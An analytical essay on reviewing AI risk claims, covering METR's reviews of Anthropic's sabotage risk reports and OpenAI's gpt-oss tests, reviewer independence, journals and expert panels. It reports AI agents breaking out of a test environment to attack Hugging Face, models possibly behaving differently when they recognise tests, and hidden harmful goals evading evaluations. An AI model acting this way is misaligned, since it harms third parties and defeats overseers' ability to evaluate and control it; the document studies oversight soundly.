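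Funders can apply this criterion to themselves by offering prizes for work that changes their minds. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its own probabilities about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed them. It estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if someone built it by 2070. An entry that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000. That would take an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of danger or about 2.3 against it, which is demanding but not unreasonable. The fund collapsed with FTX in November, before the deadline for entries, and never awarded the prizes.

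Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays, and dropped the thresholds. Judges rewarded essays for how much they informed their thinking, which could mean clarifying an idea without changing anyone's estimate. One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its makers' control. Both essays gave reasons for less alarm than was common among people who worried about AI, so the judges were at least willing to reward disagreement. Open Philanthropy said the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays. Without thresholds, outsiders can't tell how far any judge moved.

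Thresholds make it clear what a funder has promised, but the funder still decides whether an essay has changed its mind. If nobody wins, the essays may have been weak or the funder stubborn. A winning essay may have been persuasive without being sound, and a large prize attracts persuasive writers. A funder could find out more by having a third party enter a few deliberately flawed essays under invented names and publishing how the judges scored them.

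## Independence from the authors and access to their evidence

A capable and open-minded reviewer may still go easy on authors who pay them, are close to them or can stop them from publishing. Independence has at least four parts, and a reviewer can have some of them without the rest.

Financial independence means that the reviewer's income does not depend on the verdict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. An assessor who hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Personal independence means having no close ties to the authors. Intellectual independence is the hardest to check, and means that the reviewer did not learn how to think about the subject from the authors or their teachers. Independence also includes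 freedom to publish, which means that the reviewer can publish their findings without the authors' permission.

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI needed nothing from him except the report. But much of the evidence for a company's risk report concerns how the company trains and monitors its models. The company has some good reasons to keep this secret, since it could help competitors or people who want to misuse the models. The company therefore decides who sees the evidence, and can ask for something in return. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which require assessors to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before they publish it. The contract terms are also confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

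A reviewer who refuses such terms can publish freely but has to work from the public version. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has usually accepted them and told readers what they were.

### The pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions they take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

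METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how well Opus 4 could work on its own. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. One question was how much training had rewarded or penalised the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such training makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

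A reader of the public version could not have found this mistake, because Anthropic's staff had not noticed it. But METR could not directly verify some other answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models. To check for misrepresentation, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

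The redactions were small and covered technical details of training, differences between models and the state of internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the public text. METR thought they balanced commercial secrecy and openness reasonably. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate with METR. According to METR, only these redactions, and similar ones about Opus 4.1, mattered to its assessment.

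METR mainly criticised Anthropic for being overconfident about what its tests could reveal. A model might behave differently if it recognised a test, and METR thought Anthropic had not done enough to rule this out. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. It did not think any of these problems overturned the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

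An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had disappeared, many because Anthropic had fixed them. Fixing problems during review improves the report, but a reader who sees only the final review will think the original was better than it was. METR avoided this by publishing the earlier count.

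Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication and made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would look only for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

METR kept a fuller record of its next review. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to use its review of the February version because it assessed the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026).

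In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version of the report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It thought that publishing the passages would somewhat harm Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, though part of one could have been published. Anthropic said it had removed one passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought that operational security was also a reason.

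METR had two major objections. The first was again that Anthropic had not investigated how recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of any upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's agreement with the conclusion also rested partly on events rather than on Anthropic's argument, as it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

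After the March revisions, METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones and one it had already settled in private. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had focused on one stage of training as a source of harmful goals, when other stages might also produce them.

METR marked issues that it had dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic told it privately. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan of its training tasks to see whether they rewarded seeking power. METR downgraded this issue after Anthropic told it that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had looked at these and found them no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more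 worried that other experiments had undetected mistakes. Neither disclosure was in the risk report, so the review gave readers some new evidence as well as a verdict.

This time Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not use that right, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail, and that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

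### The section on automated research

The survey of 16 employees came up again in May 2026, when METR published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it.

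METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not establish it. METR had now seen the survey questions. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee could honestly choose whether they put the chance at 1% or 49%. The survey opened with a statement that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged reassuring answers.

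Five employees first answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR's March review repeated that all five had changed their answers. While preparing the May review, after weeks of reviewing the same survey, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was fifteen negative answers and one missing. Even then, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

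METR also objected to a step in the argument, because AI that could not fully automate research might still do enough of the work to speed up progress dramatically, which could be dangerous too. METR's own tests and months of public use persuaded it that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to say that employees had considered only "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, as the survey had put it. METR published one review of the section as it stood and another that assumed these corrections. The section relied heavily on unpublished evidence but had no specific redactions for METR to assess. Anthropic again had a veto over the review and removed nothing.

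That METR "agreed" in all three cases doesn't show how well each report supported its conclusion. METR found that the pilot report had strong enough evidence for its conclusion, but in May METR had to look elsewhere for support. A sponsor should ask a reviewer separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the report gives good enough reasons to believe it.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

METR can also review a method before a company has finished using it. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested whether someone malicious could retrain the larger one to reach the level of biological or cyber ability that OpenAI classifies as "High". It did this by trying to retrain the model to that level itself. OpenAI invited outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside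 the major AI companies could have run it.

OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded any that needed a long experiment. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and called 6 of them highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
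| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR counts eight, perhaps because it considered one of OpenAI's nine only partly addressed. That one was the urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had set the standard before seeing the results.

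METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and asked METR to remove one passage comparing the published paper with a confidential draft. The passage described OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, so readers lost some evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied.

### Reviewing an argument and making an independent assessment

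In each of these cases METR began with something a company had written or designed. This is an efficient way to find bad reasoning and missing evidence, but the company chooses the questions. In an independent assessment, the outsider decides what the danger is, collects evidence and builds its own argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of such an assessment. METR examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

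Approval of one part of a company's case also does not extend to the others. METR's May review of the February report did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its verdict on automated research was not an approval of the whole report. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

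An investigation can be called independent and still have a narrow remit. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI and a team from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the incident on the same day in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they spent six days at OpenAI and that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

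Readers on LessWrong objected to the terms of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One complained that the investigators could examine only one week of activity, had to keep to seven questions and could not use the model responsible for most of the attack. Another wrote that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. OpenAI had also supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. Redwood Research acknowledges that the team edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR had said that Anthropic's check of its pilot review led to no changes of tone.

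Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first two days weren't enough, and that the result was much better than having only the company's account. In six days inside the company, the investigators collected evidence they couldn't have collected from outside, but readers can't assume that they looked for problems beyond their seven questions.

### What readers can infer about evidence they cannot see

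Suppose a reviewer who has read the secret evidence approves 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. A published approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a reader's confidence that the report is sound from 50% to 75%. The ratio is still 3 if the company vetoes every unfavourable review and no favourable ones.

A veto lets a bad verdict be hidden from readers. Those who knew that a review was under way can treat its absence like a rejection and lower their confidence to 12.5%, but those who didn't know will not notice. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so a veto would have been fairly easy to notice.

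The veto may also change what the reviewer writes. If the reviewer turns half of their unfavourable verdicts into approvals to get their reviews published, they will approve 95% of sound reports and 65% of unsound ones. An approval then raises the reader's confidence that a report is sound only to 59%. Readers can't observe this softening, but a reviewer who keeps publishing serious criticisms, as METR did, is probably not doing much of it.

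In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over some reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic could still require redactions, but METR could say publicly whether it thought they were justified.

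Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority to be there, while METR was there at Anthropic's invitation.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. As a result, METR's greater access did not let it show its readers more.

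| Review | Company's power over publication | What METR had to remove or reword |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss method, October 2025 | Approval | A comparison with a confidential draft |
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Check before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Veto | Detail in one minor issue |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Veto | Nothing redacted; minor rewording after feedback |
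| Speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Someone who knows the field could check most of the reasoning in the pilot report and rely on METR only for the assurance that the hidden passages did not overturn it. Even a specialist cannot do the same in the November case, because the reasons are missing. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and readers cannot tell how different.

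METR can vouch only for the redacted material it saw. The company could still have left something out or given a wrong answer by mistake, as Anthropic did about training pressure in 2025. Outsiders should have more confidence in a review if METR checked the company's answers against data or with other employees than if it only received them.

METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for access, so its criticism, like a sympathetic reviewer's, is more informative than its agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

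### Written criteria for reviewers

Companies and regulators have begun to specify who counts as a suitable reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a section on external review of its risk reports. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code concerns outsiders who test a model, not those who comment on the company's argument.

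| | Anthropic's policy | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | "significant experience and expertise" in testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and good information security |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest in Anthropic, and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there | Evaluators must be independent, but the list of qualifications does not mention money or personal ties |
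| Publication | A public report; apart from confidential information, reviewers "will not be restricted in what they can publish" | The company passes any available reports to the EU's AI Office, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings |
| Who decides | Anthropic chooses, after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve | The company chooses and explains its choice to the AI Office |

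The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to approve reviewers and to request a review in an April 2026 revision.

Anthropic's conditions go further than the EU's on incentives. Reviewers should be "likely to be candid", and Anthropic rules out teams that "depend entirely" on AI companies for their income and standing. Because of the word "entirely", a team that would lose half its work if AI companies stopped cooperating could still qualify. The personal rules also don't cover friends and former colleagues.

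Anthropic must hold an external review, public or private, whenever the trust requests one. Otherwise, it must hold a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the trust or the officer in charge of the policy can decide that a report omits such information. The EU code instead requires companies to bring in outside evaluators unless an exemption applies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal because the field has so few evaluators.

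Reviews have not always met the written standard. In August 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the trust could have requested an external review of Anthropic's new risk report but had not. METR did review two sections that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although its policy by then promised reviewers in the full process much more freedom. Anthropic broke no rule, because it had not called this a full review, but a reader who knew the policy and saw METR's name could easily have assumed that it was.

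### A small field

None of these criteria covers intellectual independence, which critics consider the weakest point of AI risk research. The same people appear as authors, reviewers, funders and executives. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers in 2016, now runs Anthropic. Paul Christiano, another of the four advisers, founded the research centre in which METR began. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors at Open Philanthropy, was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

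These connections can weaken a review even if everyone is honest, because people who have worked together for years may share assumptions they forget to question. Their agreement then adds less than it seems to. For example, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of the main dangers in its August report. A reviewer who considers only the dangers a company lists may miss such an omission.

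The usual argument for choosing reviewers close to the field is that more distant ones would understand less. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of AI models can go wrong, for instance because a model only pretends to share its makers' aims, and most people with that knowledge work in AI safety. METR discovered the mistake about training pressure because it knew that the question mattered, and a financial auditor with the same access might never have asked it.

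Much of METR's strongest criticism required no special knowledge of AI. Any competent survey researcher could have objected to a sample of 16, a leading introduction and an answer that covered everything from 0% to 50%. With access to the responses, the same researcher could have found the missing response. METR also lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not investigate Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields.

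A company could therefore bring in reviewers from outside the field for the parts they understand and specialists for the rest. Anthropic has started to work with the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR and SecureBio. Accenture comes from outside the AI safety field and is less likely to share the field's assumptions, but it also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. It may be intellectually more independent than METR but financially less independent.

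## Who should choose the reviewers

AI companies choose who reviews their risk reports, and Open Philanthropy chose the academics who reviewed MIRI's papers. Authors, journal editors, the research community or governments could choose the reviewers instead, and each would want something different from the review.

| Chooser | What it mainly wants | How its choices could bias the verdict |
|---|---|---|
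| Authors | Useful corrections and a favourable verdict | They know who likes their work |
| Journal editors | Competent reports, delivered on time | Specialists may favour their own speciality, and editors depend on whoever accepts |
| Research community | To learn which work deserves attention | The most active school judges everyone by its own standards |
| Governments | Advice that many countries will accept | Nominees may protect national interests or avoid disputed claims |

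### Reviewers suggested by authors

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, studied 7,965 manuscripts submitted to the neuroscience section of *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 67% of manuscripts when editors picked all the reviewers themselves, 79% when they used some whom the authors had suggested, and 89% when the authors had suggested all of them.

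Reviewers nominated by authors were kinder than reviewers chosen by editors, even when both read the same manuscript. The gap in that comparison was 0.22, compared with 0.36 without that restriction, on a scale with one point between each recommendation from rejection to acceptance. Part of the larger gap may have arisen because better papers were more likely to get the reviewers their authors wanted.

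*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether work is technically sound and accurately reported, so its acceptance rates limit how confident readers can be that an accepted paper is sound. Suppose 60 of every 100 manuscripts are sound, and both kinds of panel receive the same mix. A panel that accepts 89 of the 100 must accept at least 29 unsound ones, so at most 67% of the papers it accepts (60/89) are sound. For a panel that accepts 67, the maximum is 90% (60/67). This ignores any improvements authors make during review.

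Other journals have the same problem. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) examined an atmospheric science journal that makes its reviews public. According to Acuna and colleagues, authors' nominees at that journal were between 30% and 42% more favourable than editors' nominees, so making reviews public does not seem to remove the bias.

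*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) examined 200 manuscripts in two journals, each reviewed by one person the authors had suggested and one they had not. About two-thirds of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance, and only 2–5% recommended rejection. Yet senior editorial staff who didn't know which reviewers the authors had suggested rated the two groups' reports about equally good. Letting authors choose reviewers therefore does little harm to insiders who read the reports for their reasons, but it can badly mislead outsiders who see only the verdicts.

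Editors can correct for some of this. In the same two journals, editors rejected 30 manuscripts for which an author's nominee favoured acceptance or revision and another reviewer recommended rejection. They accepted only six for which a nominee recommended acceptance and another reviewer recommended rejection.

Authors also know who will be hard on them. *PLOS ONE* let authors name people they did not want as reviewers, and editors used such a reviewer for only 49 manuscripts. These reviewers were about 0.8 points harsher than the editors' own choices for the same manuscript. A sponsor of AI risk research could ask authors to list the reviewers they want and those they don't, then invite someone from each list. Approval from someone the authors had hoped to avoid would be unusually convincing.

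Some authors look for critics themselves. In 2021 Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising how researchers study existential risk. They published the 28th version, after more than twenty people had reviewed the paper. They had sought out about half of these reviewers as scholars likely to be sceptical.

They reported that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly they identified with effective altruism. Those reviewers may have been defending their movement, or they may have known the criticised work best and seen more wrong with the criticism. Readers would need to see the reviews to tell which.

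Cremer and Kemp also wrote that some people, often senior scholars in the field, had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Funders therefore still had influence even though Cremer and Kemp chose their own reviewers, because the reviewers were thinking about grants too. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that he would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas.

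### Editors and specialists

An editor has less reason than an author to want a particular verdict but still has to decide how close a reviewer should be to the subject. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists score grant applications. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

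Li had to estimate the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones to separate reviewers' knowledge from favouritism. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains that applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the research, so they published it even without the grant. Li matched application titles to later papers and used citations to those papers to measure the applications' quality. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

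In the draft, each additional close reviewer among a committee's permanent members raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, with the total number of close reviewers held constant. This was the same advantage as a quarter of a standard deviation more quality. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when close reviewers had more influence. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

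Citations are a reasonable measure of quality in medicine, where thousands of laboratories can cite a useful result. In AI risk research, many of the people who could cite a paper belong to the same small group as its authors and reviewers. If the whole group overrates a line of work, close reviewers will approve it, their colleagues will cite it, and Li's method would count the approval as good judgement.

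Closeness to the subject can also make reviewers harsher. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment at an American medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 proposals. They assigned the proposals at random, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

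Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults, while everyone can see its merits. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, which gave the reviewers more opportunity to favour their own field. Hiding names might therefore remove some of the favouritism while keeping the benefit of reviewers from the same field. This would be difficult in AI risk research because reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper.

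Highly novel proposals also scored lower, by about as much as proposals close to the reviewer's expertise, though a little novelty raised scores. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel research is less likely to succeed. Still, an editor who sends unusual work on AI risk to established academics should expect lower scores even if the work is good. Scores from close and distant reviewers are not directly comparable, so an editor ranking several papers should give each the same mix of close and distant reviewers.

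### The Alignment Journal and The Unjournal

The Alignment Journal has had to decide how to find reviewers in a field with few established ones. It opened to all submissions in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). One of its eight senior editors usually recruits an "action editor" to lead each paper's review. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the senior editors include a former MIRI research associate and a professor of theoretical neuroscience. The journal also lists Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson among its advisers.

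Under the plans in *An alignment journal features and policies*, authors can suggest reviewers, but editors will usually invite at most one of those suggested per paper. This should limit the bias without removing it, since *PLOS ONE*'s acceptance rate was still 12 percentage points higher with a mix of author-suggested and editor-picked reviewers than with editor-picked reviewers alone.

The journal also lists papers under review on its website so that researchers can volunteer to review them. Volunteers may read more carefully because they want to do the work. They may also be the authors' friends or opponents, and an editor who checks only their expertise won't notice this.

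Editors can also use language models to find candidates. In a post about its use of AI, the Alignment Journal says it wants people with relevant knowledge whom editors would not find through citations or colleagues. A bad suggestion does little harm because an editor can ignore it. But a model may keep suggesting well-known researchers, since they have written the most online.

The planned payment is roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one tentative formula, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review would earn $1,500 if it arrived two weeks early and the reviewer also wrote the public summary. The managing editors acknowledge that editors might pay their friends more, and that some government employees cannot accept the money. They plan to let reviewers give it to charity instead.

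Two details of the plan could make the published verdicts more favorable than the research deserves. Only accepted papers get a public summary, so a reviewer who hopes to write it stands to gain $300 and some public credit if the paper is accepted. Authors who dislike the summary and can't get it changed may withdraw the paper, and then nothing is published. As with a company's veto over a review, readers can detect a withdrawal only if they knew the review was happening. The public list of papers under review should help, provided somebody tracks which ones disappear.

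The Unjournal separates reviewing from publication by paying for evaluations of research that is already public. It posts the evaluations with ratings and the authors' replies. David Reinstein, an economist, started it in 2022 and also helped write the Alignment Journal's October announcement. The Unjournal focuses on quantitative research, especially in economics and social science. Anyone can apply to be an evaluator.

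In April 2026 nine people connected with The Unjournal answered questions about how it should cover AI. The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026) reports that most did not want it to expand into technical AI safety, and that one thought the Alignment Journal and existing conferences already covered that field. Another suggested quick reviews of documents that journals don't handle, such as the reports companies publish about new models. The Unjournal had not adopted these individual opinions as policy.

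One respondent proposed reserving a few paid hours of evaluators' time before deciding which paper they would read. This was meant to speed up reviews, but it would also give reviewers less chance to select themselves by opinion, because they would accept before knowing the subject. That benefit would shrink if they could then choose among several papers, an option the summary also mentions.

A second proposal was to invite several evaluators and go ahead as soon as one had finished. This would be faster, but the first to finish might be someone who had made up their mind before reading.

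### The dispute over reviewing on the Alignment Forum

A research community can also review its own work without an editor. LessWrong users reassess older posts in a yearly review. Someone proposed a similar review of 2018 alignment research, perhaps on the Alignment Forum, but Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected.

Shah saw two very different approaches to AI safety, which he called "MIRI-rationalist" and "everyone else", admitting that the labels were uncharitable. He thought that both sides' work might be useful, but that neither side understood why the other's was. He therefore expected each side's ratings of the other's work to be weak evidence of its value, with a good rating having a likelihood ratio close to 1.

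Shah also doubted that the forum represented the field. He counted only two participants from his centre, which had about ten graduate students besides its professors and other staff, and one each from the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone had suggested giving each organisation a block of votes, but Shah replied that this would give a great deal of power to the few members who took part. He was one of them, and he considered himself closer to MIRI's outlook than most of his colleagues were.

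Another participant saw nothing wrong with one school publishing a list of what it valued in other people's research, since readers who disagreed could respond with arguments. Shah was willing to accept such a list but worried about a formal ranking, because newcomers would take it as the judgement of the whole field. He compared this to having biologists decide which physics papers journals should publish. He also believed that people seldom abandon the first approach they learn, so a misleading ranking could affect them for years.

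A defender of the review answered by citing GiveWell, which tells donors what it is trying to achieve and ranks charities by that standard. Charities with other aims can ignore the ranking. Alignment reviewers could similarly present their results as "the work that people with these assumptions found most useful". Outsiders would then know that a low rating might reflect only a difference in assumptions.

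The argument resumed a few years later, when someone reported that many researchers, including Shah and Buck Shlegeris, wanted more review of alignment research. Shah replied that he had often complained about confused work but was not optimistic about reviews. He thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the problem, and he expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the research was worth doing. Shlegeris agreed with him.

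One reply was that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah accepted this but still did not expect reviewers to catch much. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious flaw that the authors missed. A mediocre reviewer who catches 30% of these flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound papers will raise six real problems and eight false ones. An author who can check each objection in an hour should welcome this reviewer, but an outsider who can't check them will learn much less, since most of the objections are wrong.

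Someone else suggested dividing each review into two parts, one on whether the research matters and one on its methods. Reviewers from opposing schools could assess the methods and leave readers to decide whether the research matters. A researcher who thinks a line of work is useless may still find an error in its proofs, though they may not know the methods well enough to do so.

Good criticism may already exist in private. Shah said he often gave authors comments on their papers, but that making these public would take perhaps ten times as much work because strangers would need more explanation. A community review that relies on volunteers will therefore miss much of what its best reviewers think. Paying them, as the Alignment Journal does, is one way to get them to write it down.

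### Panels nominated by governments

Governments need reviews that officials in many countries will trust. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The expert panel that advises Bengio has members from 30 countries, nominated by governments invited to the summit, and representatives of the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, according to the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Its procedures call for members to work together to reach consensus. The report should present disagreements among experts objectively, and it can record dissenting views.

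Having thirty governments choose the reviewers prevents any single funder or school of thought from picking the panel. Members from different countries may also notice different problems. For example, an expert from a country with no large AI company might ask how that country could respond to an accident caused by a model built elsewhere. But a government may pass over its best researcher for a reliable official or for someone who will protect its AI industry.

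Requiring consensus makes a panel's agreement more informative than its silence. Suppose a panel of 30 publishes only statements that every member accepts, and that each member independently accepts 98% of well-supported statements and 80% of poorly supported ones. The whole panel would accept about 55% of the well-supported statements and only 0.1% of the others, so a reader could rely heavily on anything it published. But it would also leave out 45% of the well-supported statements. A reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be well supported should therefore lower that only to 31% after finding it missing. Recording dissent reduces this loss, because readers can also see claims that most members accepted.

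Members from one region or profession will not judge independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from these figures. The choice of chair may also matter more than that of any one member. The UK appointed Bengio a few months after he signed the statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether a different chair, advised by the same panel, would have produced a different report.

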